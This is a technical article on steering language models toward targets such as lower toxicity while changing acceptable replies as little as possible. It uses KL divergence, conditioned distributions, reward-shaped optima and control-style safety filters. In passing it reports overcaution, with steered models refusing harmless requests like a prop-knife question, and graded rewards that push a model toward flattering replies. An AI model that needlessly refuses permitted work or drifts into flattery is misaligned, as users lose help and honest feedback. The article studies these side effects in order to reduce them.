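# Steering methods that leave already-acceptable model outputs untouched

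## What it means to leave an acceptable output alone

A steering method is any procedure that moves a language model's outputs toward a target, such as a style, a language or a level of caution. Developers can train the model further, intervene while it generates text, or screen its outputs. The running example is a chat model whose developers want fewer toxic replies. Most of its replies are already polite, so an ideal method would change only the toxic ones. Real methods usually change more than that, and how much more varies considerably between methods.

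### How a language model produces a reply

A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, called the prompt. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the network turns the text so far into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a stack of layers to produce one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the results gives the probabilities. The system draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The same prompt can therefore yield a different reply each time, which makes it hard to define what "unchanged" means.

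A steering method replaces one probability distribution with another, and the usual measure of how far apart the two lie is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Write p for the base model, meaning the model before steering, and q for the steered one. For each possible reply y, take the natural logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, then average these logarithms, weighting each by the new probability:

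KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) · ln( q(y) / p(y) )

The unit is the nat. The result is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. Suppose a customer complains about a late parcel and the base model has only three possible replies:

| Reply | Base model | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry, let me check where it is." | 0.60 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| "I understand. What is the order number?" | 0.30 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
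| "Stop whining." | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| KL divergence from the base model, in nats | 0 | 0.105 | 0.336 |

Both steered versions remove the insult. Version A deletes it and scales up the probabilities of the other two replies in proportion, which gives a divergence of ln(1/0.9), or 0.105 nats. Version B also swaps the probabilities of the two polite replies, which isn't needed to remove the insult, and the divergence more than triples. No method can remove the insult with a divergence below 0.105 nats, as the next section proves, so the other 0.231 nats in version B are collateral change. The order of the two distributions matters. Measured from q to p instead, the divergence would be infinite for both versions, because the base model sometimes gives a reply that they never give.

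### Four families of steering method

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty retrains the model. The model writes many replies, a scoring program rewards the polite ones, and training makes rewarded replies more likely. A penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the base model limits how much training changes the model's output distribution.

Guidance during generation leaves the trained network unchanged and adjusts the logits at each token. A second model or a classifier estimates how the sentence is likely to continue, and the method lowers the scores of tokens that tend to lead to an insult.

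Output filtering happens after the model finishes its reply. A toxicity classifier scores the reply, and the system either sends it or takes another action, such as generating a new reply, rewriting the original or refusing.

Activation steering edits a model's activations while it runs. *Steering Without Side Effects* (Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2024) describes a common method. Researchers collect good and bad responses to the same requests, such as a request for instructions on hotwiring a car. They average the activations at a given layer over each set of responses, then subtract the bad average from the good one. Adding a multiple of the resulting vector to the model's activations at every token makes the model somewhat more cautious. This simplest form of the method adds the vector whatever the user asks, even when the request is harmless, such as one for a soup recipe.

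### Three senses of "untouched"

In the strictest sense, leaving an acceptable output alone means returning the same text verbatim. Computer scientists who build monitors for running programs have long worked with this standard. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, analysed monitors that can halt a program or suppress some of its actions when it departs from a security policy. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) gives the two conditions that this line of work places on a monitor. Soundness means that the monitored system never violates the policy, and transparency means that the monitor does not alter valid executions. An output filter can meet the transparency condition exactly, because its result can be compared with a draft. A retrained model has no such draft, because it draws its reply directly from its new distribution.

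For methods that reshape the distribution, leaving acceptable outputs alone is better defined as preserving their probabilities relative to one another. The base model in the table apologises twice as often as it asks for the order number. Version A keeps that ratio and version B inverts it.

Passing acceptable outputs through verbatim does not guarantee that their proportions stay the same. If a filter leaves every polite draft unchanged and replaces "Stop whining" with the apology, customers get the apology 70 per cent of the time and the question 30 per cent, so the ratio changes from 2:1 to 7:3. If the filter substitutes a stock refusal instead, the two polite replies keep their ratio, but one customer in ten receives a text that the base model almost never produced. If the base model gave that refusal a probability of one in a million, the divergence would be about 1.15 nats, eleven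 times that of version A.

The loosest sense is behavioural: a judge, human or machine, finds no difference. Stickland and colleagues use it when they report results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions on subjects such as role-play, mathematics and coding, with GPT-4 grading the answers. Their best method cost the model 1.5 per cent of its score. This sense forgives rewording, and it is probably closest to what users care about, but it depends entirely on what the judge gets to see. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, split the question into three checks:

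- general specificity, whether fluency and unrelated abilities survive;
- control specificity, whether closely related behaviours survive, such as refusing harmful requests after steering has reduced needless refusals;
- robustness specificity, whether those related behaviours still hold when the inputs shift or a user tries to manipulate the model.

Of the twelve earlier methods and benchmarks reviewed, eight had checked fluency or benchmark scores, two had looked at related behaviours (one only in part), and none had tested robustness. In the study's own experiments, steered models largely passed the general and control checks but consistently did worse on robustness, a problem that testing only ordinary prompts would have missed.

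### Benign inputs and mixed inputs

All three senses concern outputs, but the prompt also matters. A benign input is a prompt on which the base model's behaviour already meets the target, such as a request for a soup recipe, and any change there is collateral. A mixed input draws both acceptable and unacceptable replies, like the parcel complaint, which the base model answers politely nine times in ten. Steering must raise the success rate, meaning the probability that an output is acceptable, above 0.9 on this prompt. The probability removed from the insult must go to the polite replies, so their absolute probabilities cannot all stay the same, though their ratios can.

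A method can leave benign prompts alone and still change acceptable replies to other prompts. For example, a detector that reads the prompt can switch steering off for soup recipes, but steering still applies to every reply to a flagged prompt, including replies that would have been polite without it.

Designers have to decide which examples to protect. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) uses a source set of undesired examples, a target set of desired ones, and a control set that steering should leave unaffected. When the target is broad, such as safe content in general, the control set is the same as the target set, because steering should leave safe content unchanged. When the target is narrow, such as a particular refusal phrase, the control set has to be broader than the target set, or the model may learn to refuse harmless requests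 too.

### Why people want this property

The usual reason for leaving acceptable outputs alone is to preserve the model's capabilities. Stickland and colleagues found that steering vectors strong enough to improve safety also made ordinary answers worse, in some cases by about one point on MT-Bench, which they compare to halving the computing power used for the model's original training. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) found that side effects were common across 67 behaviours in three models, so the problem is not limited to toxicity.

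Predictability matters to anyone who has built on a model. Stickland and colleagues point out that most queries are unproblematic. Retraining the whole model to fix its responses to a few queries can change its behaviour in every user's workflow.

A method that makes a model more cautious about every request will tend to produce more needless refusals. Goyal and Daumé give the example of a model refusing to explain how to make a realistic prop knife for a play because the request resembles a dangerous one.

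Leaving acceptable outputs alone also preserves good behaviour that nobody wrote down. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this in hardware. For circuit designs too complex to verify in full, it adds a small circuit, called a shield, that enforces a few critical properties and corrects the design's output only if necessary and as little as possible. In its example, a traffic-light controller must never give both roads green at once, and must give both red when an emergency vehicle approaches. A shield that always showed red to both roads would satisfy these rules, but it would also override the original controller, which may manage traffic flow, pedestrian buttons and the weather in ways the rules don't cover.

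The same holds for toxic replies. A toxicity test doesn't measure whether a reply is true or useful, so a model that answered every question with "Have a nice day" would pass it.

### The safety filter in control engineering

Control engineers use the term "safety filter" for a device that sits between a controller and a machine and overrides the controller only when its command would be unsafe. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan et al., 2019) traces the mathematics to Nagumo, who in the 1940s worked out the conditions under which a system that starts inside a given set of states never leaves it. The modern version uses a function h that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge. The filter limits how fast h can fall, and the limit tightens as h approaches zero. Among the commands that respect this limit, the filter picks the one closest to the controller's original command.

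Suppose a car is approaching a wall, and a rule caps its speed in metres per second at half its distance from the wall in metres. At ten metres, the cap is 5 metres per second. The rule leaves a command of 4 metres per second unchanged and reduces a command of 8 to 5, whereas a cruder device would brake hard.

The best-known success is the F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a flight over Arizona in May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds before the system rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system's designers had ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third, and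 Hobbs and colleagues report that this order proved critical to its acceptance. To define interference, the designers used a 1995 study in which pilots dived at the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. From the results, they decided that an automatic recovery does not count as a nuisance if it begins with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

Not every safety filter intervenes this little. *Advanced safety filter based on SOS Control Barrier and Lyapunov Functions* (2024) points out that the standard definition sets no limit on how far a filter may alter the original command, and proposes a design with a "nominal region" in which the filter does nothing. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three existing designs by the sets of states in which each stays inactive. The same comparison makes sense for steering methods.

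Several groups have applied the idea to language models, and *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) reviews some of the work on toxic text. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, build filters for models that act in the world, with a monitor, a fallback policy and a switching rule. They warn that refusal is not always safe, because a model that declines to steer a car heading for an obstacle causes a crash. Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *BarrierSteer*, apply the barrier condition to a model's activations and compute the smallest correction that satisfies it.

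However, "smallest" there refers to distance between activations, and a small change in activations can shift the output probabilities a lot or hardly at all. A filter that is minimal in the engineers' sense may therefore not be minimal in KL divergence.

### When the test is wrong

Every method described so far relies on a test of acceptability, which can miss a toxic reply or flag a polite one (a false positive). Engineers weigh these two errors differently from case to case. According to Hobbs and colleagues, lift doors can tolerate false alarms, since people can take the stairs, but must almost never miss a person in the way. But one F-16 pilot thought that a single unneeded pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch off the system that triggered it.

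When most outputs are already acceptable, even a low false-positive rate can mean that more good outputs are flagged than bad ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 replies in 1,000 are toxic, and that a classifier catches nine of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the polite ones. A method that steered only the flagged replies would still alter about 50 good replies to fix nine bad ones. Real detectors can do worse. Stickland and colleagues trained a simple detector of suspicious prompts on the model's activations and chose the lowest layer at which it clearly beat chance, which meant recognising more than 60 per cent of ordinary MT-Bench questions as safe. A detector just above that threshold would wrongly flag nearly two in five harmless questions.

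Formal guarantees do not remove the problem. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that a robot's safety filter protects only if the constraints it checks are valid, and Tran and colleagues state that their guarantees hold only if the learned classifier captures the intended safety property. In *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) prove that their filter keeps a toxicity score below its threshold by a fixed margin, but they say that the proof concerns an idealised model and the score, not a deployed system. If the filter has to use a smooth approximation of the real classifier, they reduce the guaranteed margin by the largest gap between the two. Nobody has a comparable bound on the gap between a classifier's score and what readers find toxic.

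The margin also makes the filter change replies that the classifier scores as only just acceptable, because they fall within the margin. Widening it lets fewer toxic replies through but changes more of the polite ones.

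## The smallest change that meets a target

Suppose for now that the test of acceptability makes no mistakes. On a given prompt, the base model gives an acceptable reply with some probability z, its base success rate. Any method that raises this rate to a given target must change the model's output distribution by at least some minimum amount. Both this minimum and the distribution that attains it have exact formulas, so we can calculate how much of a method's change was avoidable.

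### Discarding and drawing again

The simplest way to guarantee an acceptable reply is to draw one from the base model, check it, and draw again if it fails. Statisticians call this rejection sampling. The chance of getting a particular acceptable reply y on the first draw is p(y). If z is the chance that a draw is acceptable, the chance of failing once and then getting y is (1 − z) · p(y), the chance of failing twice and then getting it is (1 − z)² · p(y), and so on. These terms add up to p(y)/z, so rejection sampling divides the probability of every acceptable reply by z and reduces that of every unacceptable reply to zero.

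This is the conditioned distribution, which is the base model's distribution restricted to acceptable outputs and rescaled to sum to one. Version A of the reply to the parcel complaint was an example, with z = 0.9. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes the same construction for a dialogue system that must never curse but may otherwise behave normally. The construction gives texts with curses probability zero and multiplies the probabilities of all other texts by the same factor.

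No distribution that is always acceptable lies closer to the base model. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, whose experiments link smaller divergences to less forgetting, give a short proof. Let q be any distribution that produces only acceptable replies, and let c be the conditioned distribution. For an acceptable reply, p(y) = z · c(y), so

ln( q(y) / p(y) ) = ln( q(y) / c(y) ) − ln z

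Averaging over replies, with each weighted by q(y), gives

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖c) − ln z

The term −ln z is the same for every method, because z depends only on the base model and the test. The other term is a KL divergence, so it can't be negative, and it is zero only when q equals c. The smallest possible total is therefore −ln z, and only the conditioned distribution achieves it.

For the parcel complaint, that is the 0.105 nats of version A. The smallest change rises to 0.693 nats when the base model succeeds half the time, and to 4.6 nats when it succeeds once in a hundred tries. It doesn't depend on the length of the replies or the number of acceptable ones.

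Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) call this distribution the "gold model" in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*. The requirement to stay close to the base model rules out trivial solutions, such as answering everything with "Have a nice day".

### An example with four replies

Suppose someone shows the chat model a poem and asks for an opinion. The base model has four possible replies, and the last one fails the toxicity test.

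| Reply | Base model | Conditioned distribution | Another method |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Nice work." | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.90 |
| "The second verse drags." | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| "Try a shorter last line." | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.05 |
| "This is rubbish." | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| KL divergence from the base model, in nats | 0 | 0.223 | 0.425 |

The base success rate is 0.8, so the change needed to remove every insult is −ln 0.8, or 0.223 nats. The conditioned distribution and the other method both achieve this, so both would get a perfect score on a toxicity test. But the other method changes the model by 0.425 nats, and nearly half of that (0.202 nats) is collateral change that has nothing to do with insults. It makes the model flatter people. Useful criticism makes up only 10 per cent of its replies, compared with 37.5 per cent under the conditioned distribution.

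### Targets below 100 per cent

Developers often settle for a success rate a that is higher than z but below 1. *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) derives the smallest change for this case in order to analyze self-distillation (training a model to imitate a copy of itself that has seen extra information, such as the solution).

The derivation sorts replies into an acceptable and an unacceptable group. The steered model gives an acceptable reply a probability of a times that reply's share of the acceptable group. In the base model, the probability is z times the reply's original share. The logarithm of the ratio therefore splits into ln(a/z), which is the same for the whole group, and a second part that compares the two shares. Unacceptable replies work the same way, with 1 − a and 1 − z in place of a and z. Write q⁺ and p⁺ for the steered and base distributions within the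 acceptable group, and q⁻ and p⁻ for those within the unacceptable group. Averaging over all replies gives

KL(q‖p) = [ a ln(a/z) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − z)) ] + a · KL(q⁺‖p⁺) + (1 − a) · KL(q⁻‖p⁻)

The bracket depends only on the two success rates, so every method that reaches a must make at least this much change. This is the necessary change. The last two terms are the collateral change, and they are zero only if the method keeps the original proportions within each group. The optimum therefore multiplies the probability of every acceptable reply by a/z and of every unacceptable one by (1 − a)/(1 − z). When a is 1, the bracket reduces to −ln z.

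A developer could achieve this optimum by resampling only some of the failures. In the poem example, with a target of 95 per cent, the system would let a quarter of the insults through and replace each of the others by resampling until a reply passed.

The necessary change rises slowly at first and then steeply:

| Target success rate for the poem | Necessary change, in nats |
|---|---|
| 0.80 (the base model) | 0 |
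| 0.90 | 0.037 |
| 0.95 | 0.094 |
| 0.99 | 0.181 |
| 1.00 | 0.223 |

Raising the success rate from 99 to 100 per cent requires more divergence than raising it from 80 to 90, so comparing methods by their total divergence is misleading unless they reach the same success rate. If the unsteered model succeeds 80 per cent of the time, a method that reaches 99 per cent with a divergence of 0.20 nats has 0.019 nats of collateral change, while one that reaches 90 per cent with only 0.10 nats has 0.063, more than three times as much.

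The split also has a loophole, because its formula uses the rate that the method achieved rather than the rate the developer needs. If a developer needs 95 per cent and the method delivers 99, the formula counts the extra 0.087 nats as necessary. Whether that extra change is a bonus or unwanted depends on what the developer asked for.

On a benign input the necessary change is zero, so finding the collateral change takes no formula, only a comparison of the two models.

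### Measuring in the other direction

The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, but for targets below 100 per cent the ideal is the same in either order. Wang and colleagues prove that the same rescaled distribution also minimises the divergence from the base model to the steered one, the direction that Shenfeld and colleagues found to predict forgetting best.

The choice of direction does affect how serious a given departure looks. Suppose a method reaches 95 per cent on the poem but stops producing "Try a shorter last line", and divides that reply's probability proportionally between the other two acceptable replies. The collateral change is 0.127 nats with the usual KL(q‖p), but infinite with KL(p‖q), as it was for both versions of the parcel reply. The usual direction therefore penalises the loss of good answers fairly lightly, so anyone who cares about variety should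 check for it separately.

### Why a trained model can't simply copy the ideal

The conditioned distribution is easy to define, and resampling draws from it exactly, but it is much harder to build a model that produces it directly, one token at a time. Kim and colleagues illustrate this with a test that forbids the word "bad". One approach is to sample many texts from the base model, discard those that contain the word, and train the model on the rest. But this training never lowers a token's probability to exactly zero, so the word can still appear.

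Another approach is to delete "bad" from the vocabulary at each step and rescale the probabilities of the remaining tokens. This guarantees that the word never appears, but it distorts the relative probabilities of acceptable texts. The probability the model would have given to "bad" goes only to texts that begin with the same words. Conditioning would spread it over all acceptable texts, including those that begin differently.

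Kim and colleagues prove that for some base models and some easily checked tests, no efficient token-by-token model, however it is built, can match the conditioned distribution. The proof assumes P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems whose solutions are quick to check are not quick to solve. For example, a base model might write out a hard puzzle followed by a guess at the solution, and the test might accept only correct guesses. A model that matched the conditioned distribution would give positive probability to solvable puzzles and none to the others. Those probabilities could be used to tell quickly whether a given puzzle had a solution, which the conjecture rules out.

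This is a deliberately constructed worst case, and it rules out only an exact match, so a trained model can still come close. But any method that retrains the model or adjusts its tokens during generation will probably cause some collateral change, so it is more useful to ask how much change a method causes than whether it causes any.

### What the ideal leaves out

Korbak and colleagues distinguish between a developer choosing the wrong target distribution and a method approximating the right one badly. Collateral change measures only the second failure, but the conditioned distribution can itself be a poor target.

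It is least useful when z is close to zero. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* measured how often a base model happened to satisfy a formal grammar.

*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) reports that fewer than 1 per cent of 500 attempts on each benchmark were valid. At that rate the necessary change is more than 4.6 nats, and resampling needs over a hundred draws for each valid output. Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) try to reduce this kind of waste in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*. When acceptable replies are that rare, they may also be acceptable for odd reasons. If a model swears in all but one reply in ten thousand, the clean ones may be blank, cut short or in the wrong language. Conditioning would make such replies the norm, and none of that would count as collateral change. If the base model never produces an acceptable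 reply, the conditioned distribution doesn't exist.

Conditioning also keeps the base model's other flaws. In the poem example, the base model gives five flattering replies for every three useful criticisms, and conditioning preserves that ratio. Flattery also rises from 50 to 62.5 per cent of all replies, because flattering replies always pass the toxicity test and blunt ones sometimes fail. Any trait that is more common among replies that pass the test increases in the same way, so the model's average behaviour can change even though the proportions among acceptable replies stay fixed.

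The test can also be wrong. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags "The second verse drags" as toxic. Resampling now removes that reply as well as the insult, a change of −ln 0.6, or 0.511 nats. All of this change is necessary to satisfy the faulty test, but only 0.223 nats would be necessary to satisfy a correct one. The other 0.288 nats are collateral, which a developer can't detect without a better test.

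Finally, KL divergence depends only on probabilities, not on what the replies mean. Shifting probability between "Nice work" and "Good job" can produce as much divergence as shifting it between a true answer and a false one. The problem is worse for rare disasters. If a method raises the probability of a catastrophic reply from one in a million to one in a thousand, and scales down everything else in proportion, the divergence is about 0.006 nats. That is far less than the divergence from removing the insult in the poem example, though the change could do far more harm.

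The optimum also doesn't distinguish between milder and worse replies within the unacceptable group. Suppose the base model's bad replies to the poem consist of rudeness, with a probability of 0.15, and threats, with a probability of 0.05. For a target of 95 per cent, the optimum cuts both to a quarter of their original probability, so some threats remain. A method that removed every threat and left rudeness at 0.05 would be better, but it would register 0.014 nats of collateral change. A single pass-or-fail test can't separate threats from rudeness, so developers who care about the difference need a stricter test for threats.

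### Why not always give the best reply?

One objection to aiming for a typical acceptable reply is that it wastes quality. On this view, if some reply to the poem is the best, the model should give it every time instead of drawing at random from the merely acceptable ones, and anyone who wants variety can reward it directly. Staying close to the base model would then be a stopgap for developers who haven't yet worked out what they want.

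Korbak and colleagues reply that the full distribution is worth keeping even for tasks such as translation, where a user wants one good answer. The spread of a model's answers indicates its uncertainty. The most probable text is also often poor, and methods that use the whole distribution can improve on it. These are good reasons to preserve the distribution inside the system, but not to give the user a random draw from it.

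Variety has a more direct value when a system can try several times. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, trained a model to write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. They used about 10,000 solvable problems and kept 200 for testing. Ordinary reinforcement learning, with no KL penalty, made the model much more likely to succeed on its first attempt. But with sixteen attempts per problem, the original model solved more problems, and on one problem the trained model wrote the same proof all sixteen times.

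Kruszewski and colleagues then used the conditioned distribution as a training target, with a distance measure that penalises missing proofs more heavily. The resulting model solved more problems than any rival when allowed 256 attempts, and did considerably better than the original model on its first attempt. To get the highest first-attempt success, they had to change the distance measure, and the model then solved fewer problems within 256 attempts. They conclude that variety is lost because of how training approximates the target, and that the target itself is sound. The evidence comes from one model and one kind of task, but the task has a perfect checker, so the case for always giving the best answer should be strongest there.

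Most tests are imperfect, which is another reason for restraint. *Embedded Agency* (2019) discusses quantilizers, proposed agents that pick at random from the better actions in a trusted distribution instead of taking the one that looks best. A random pick from a large heap of apples with one rotten one is very likely safe, but a search for the highest-scoring apple may find the rotten one if its defect also inflates its score.

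A quantilizer that draws from the top tenth of a base model's replies samples from the model's distribution conditioned on an acceptable reply, where "acceptable" means "in the top tenth". The smallest KL divergence from the base model that achieves this is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. Conditioning also guarantees that no reply becomes more than 1/z times as likely as before, where z is the base model's probability of giving an acceptable reply. A small KL divergence alone does not guarantee this. With z = 0.8, the probability of a disastrous reply that passes the test can rise from one in a million to at most 1.25 in a million. With the top tenth, it can rise to ten in a million. Always choosing the highest-scoring reply has no such limit and could make the disaster certain. The guarantee is useful only if the base model rarely produces disasters, and it weakens as the test gets stricter.

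*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that quantilizers would significantly reduce an agent's performance because they restrict all of its planning and execution, and does not expect them to be a cost-effective safety measure. This objection is serious for an agent that must find one excellent plan, but weaker for a developer who wants fewer insults, because a toxicity score doesn't show which polite reply is best. Choosing the least toxic reply to every poem would probably mean answering "Nice work" each time, a change of 0.693 nats, of which 0.470 are collateral.

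The disagreement is therefore mostly about how far to trust the score. A developer with a reliable measure of quality can raise the standard for an acceptable reply and accept the larger change needed to meet it. But if the measure detects only insults, raising the standard mostly favors bland replies.

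## Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Resampling draws exactly from the conditioned distribution, but the system has to write another draft whenever one fails. Reinforcement learning moves that work into training, where a scoring program gives each reply y a reward r(y).

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes two common sources of reward. A reward model is a second network that learns from human judgements about which of two replies is better and gives graded scores. A verifier checks something definite, such as the answer to a maths problem, and usually returns a pass or a fail. The choice between them strongly affects whether acceptable outputs keep the same probabilities relative to one another.

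### The objective and its optimum

On a single prompt, training tries to maximise

J(q) = Σ q(y) · r(y) − b · KL(q‖p)

Here p is the base model, q is the model in training, and b is a positive number the developer chooses. A large b keeps q close to p, while a small b lets q move further from p to increase the reward.

The best possible q has a simple formula. Multiply each reply's base probability by exp(r(y)/b), then divide by W, the sum of all these products, so that the probabilities add up to one:

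q*(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/b) / W

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Rearranging the formula gives r(y) = b · ln(q*(y)/p(y)) + b · ln W. Putting this into the objective makes the terms in p cancel, which leaves

J(q) = b · ln W − b · KL(q‖q*)

W depends only on the base model, the reward and b, so training can't change it. The divergence is smallest only when q equals q*, so q* is the unique optimum. Maximising the penalised reward is therefore the same task as matching a fixed target distribution.

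### The Bayesian reading

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule. The base model is the prior, exp(r(y)/b) is the evidence about each reply, and q* is the posterior. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a reply is inoffensive, and b is 1, then exp(r(y)) is that probability, and q* is the distribution of the base model's replies given that the reply is inoffensive. When the probability is 0 or 1 for every reply, q* is the conditioned distribution. Replies with values in between lose probability in proportion to the chance that they are offensive.

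The coefficient b sets the strength of the evidence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a strong penalty as producing a modest update and a very weak one as treating the observation as absolute truth.

This reading explains why the penalty matters. Without it, the optimum puts all the probability on the highest-scoring replies, regardless of how the base model distributed it. Korbak and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning without a divergence term degenerates, while methods that minimise a divergence without being reinforcement learning work well. They conclude that the divergence is the essential part. They also admit that their account helps little in choosing b, and that it doesn't explain why average reward rose roughly with the square root of the divergence in one set of experiments.

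### Pass/fail rewards keep the proportions

If every acceptable reply gets a reward of 1 and every other reply gets 0, the formula multiplies the probability of every acceptable reply by the same factor, so the ratios between those probabilities don't change. The same is true among the unacceptable replies. This is the optimum from the previous section for targets below 100 per cent, so the collateral change is zero.

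The odds of success (the success rate divided by the failure rate) rise by a factor of exp(1/b). In the poem example, the base success rate is 80 per cent, so the odds are 4. A 95 per cent success rate requires odds of 19, which means setting b to about 0.64. A 99 per cent rate requires a b of about 0.31. Dymetman recommends stating the target success rate directly because b is hard to interpret. As b approaches zero, the optimum approaches the conditioned distribution. But when b is exactly zero, every distribution that always passes is equally good, including one that answers "Nice work" every time.

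The same value of b has different effects on different prompts. The value that raises the success rate on the poem prompt from 80 to 99 per cent would raise a 1 per cent success rate on another prompt to only 20 per cent. On a benign input where every reply passes, all the rewards are equal, so the exponential factors cancel and the optimum is the base model.

### Graded rewards do not

If two acceptable replies get different rewards, the formula changes their ratio by exp(difference/b). With b = 0.1, rewards of 1.0 and 0.8 change it by exp(2), or about 7.4. Suppose a reward model likes the compliment in the poem example slightly more than the two criticisms:

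| Reply | Base model | Pass/fail reward | Optimum | Graded reward | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nice work." | 0.50 | 1 | 0.625 | 1.0 | 0.925 |
| "The second verse drags." | 0.20 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.8 | 0.050 |
| "Try a shorter last line." | 0.10 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.8 | 0.025 |
| "This is rubbish." | 0.20 | 0 | 0.00001 | 0 | 0.00002 |
| KL divergence from the base model, in nats | 0 | | 0.223 | | 0.465 |

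Both rewards nearly eliminate the insult. The graded reward also cuts useful criticism from 30 per cent of replies to 7.5 per cent, and more than half of its divergence is collateral change. This happens at the exact optimum, so better training wouldn't fix it.

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also changes outputs on benign prompts. Suppose the base model answers a request for a soup recipe with one of two good replies, each equally likely, and their rewards are 1.0 and 0.8. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, the optimal policy gives the first reply 88 per cent of the time. It diverges from the base model by 0.33 nats on a prompt that needed no change.

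The Bayesian reading lets us ask whether the reward gap deserves this much weight. Developers usually train reward models so that a gap of 0.2 means a rater would prefer the higher-scoring reply about 55 per cent of the time. With b = 0.1, training turns that faint preference into a sevenfold change in the ratio of the two replies' probabilities. Human judgements are also noisy. In two studies that Korbak and colleagues cite, annotators agreed with one another only 68 and 72 per cent of the time.

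A larger b changes the ratio between the two good replies less, but it also weakens the steering. With b = 1, the ratio changes by a factor of only 1.22, but the insult still appears 9 per cent of the time.

### Flattening the reward

A developer who wants to preserve acceptable replies can give them all the same reward. The crudest way is to set a threshold and give a reward of 1 to replies that score at or above it and 0 to the rest. The replies that pass keep their original proportions relative to each other, but small scoring errors near the threshold have large effects. If the threshold is 0.80 and b is 0.1, a reply that scores 0.79 loses probability by a factor of about 22,000 relative to one that scores 0.80.

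A cap is gentler. It lowers all scores above the line to the line and leaves the rest unchanged. In the poem example, a cap of 0.8 gives the three polite replies equal rewards, while a reply that scores 0.79 loses only about 10 per cent relative to them. The drawback is that borderline failures are left almost untouched. A cap also favours mild failures over severe ones, which counts as collateral change but may be welcome.

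Constraint-based training minimises the KL divergence subject to a required success rate. The solution has the same exponential form as before, but the training procedure finds b automatically, strengthening the reward when the success rate is below the requirement and weakening it when the rate is above. If the requirement is 95 per cent, the objective gives the model no incentive to reach 99.

The effect on acceptable outputs depends on whether the constraint applies to the average over prompts or to each prompt. An average constraint leads to a single b, which raises the odds of success by the same factor on every prompt, even those that already exceed the target. A separate constraint for each prompt would leave those prompts alone, but each prompt would need its own b, and new prompts from users wouldn't have one.

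### How a trained network misses the optimum

The formula assumes that the probabilities of replies to each prompt can be set freely without affecting other prompts. In a real network, the same weights produce the reply to every prompt, so an update that makes the parcel reply more polite can also change the soup recipe.

The KL penalty usually doesn't capture changes in the model's outputs on prompts outside the training set. In the standard objective, as given in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (Sabbaghi, Pappas et al., 2026), the divergence is averaged over the training prompts. If none of those prompts is about soup, changes to the model's soup recipes add nothing to the penalty.

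Sabbaghi and colleagues show how far such changes can spread, though they used ordinary fine-tuning with no penalty. They trained five models for safety, then fine-tuned them on grade-school maths problems. Safety and helpfulness scores both fell as the models moved away from their starting points, but larger models lost less. Helpfulness nearly collapsed at a divergence of around 0.3 nats per token, which adds up to about 60 nats over a 200-token reply. Meeting a target that the base model hits once in a hundred tries needs only 4.6 nats for the whole reply.

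The training algorithm also adds distortions. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm, samples a group of replies to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the reply's advantage, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of every token in that reply. With a pass/fail reward, if every reply in a group passes, all the advantages are zero and the reward produces no update for that prompt.

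With a graded reward, dividing by the standard deviation can exaggerate trivial differences. If four soup recipes score 0.80 and four score 0.82, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if four had failed and four had passed. Sabbaghi and colleagues omit this division because it biases training according to prompt difficulty, a related problem.

Even a pass/fail reward can distort the proportions before training converges. The model samples common replies more often, so it reinforces them more often. An idealised model might have one adjustable logit for each reply to the poem and be trained by many small gradient steps on a pass/fail reward without a penalty. When this model reaches a 99 per cent success rate, "Nice work" has risen from 50 to 84 per cent of replies, whereas the ideal is 62. The divergence is 0.30 nats, but only 0.18 are needed for that success rate. With a penalty and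 enough further training, the original ratios would return.

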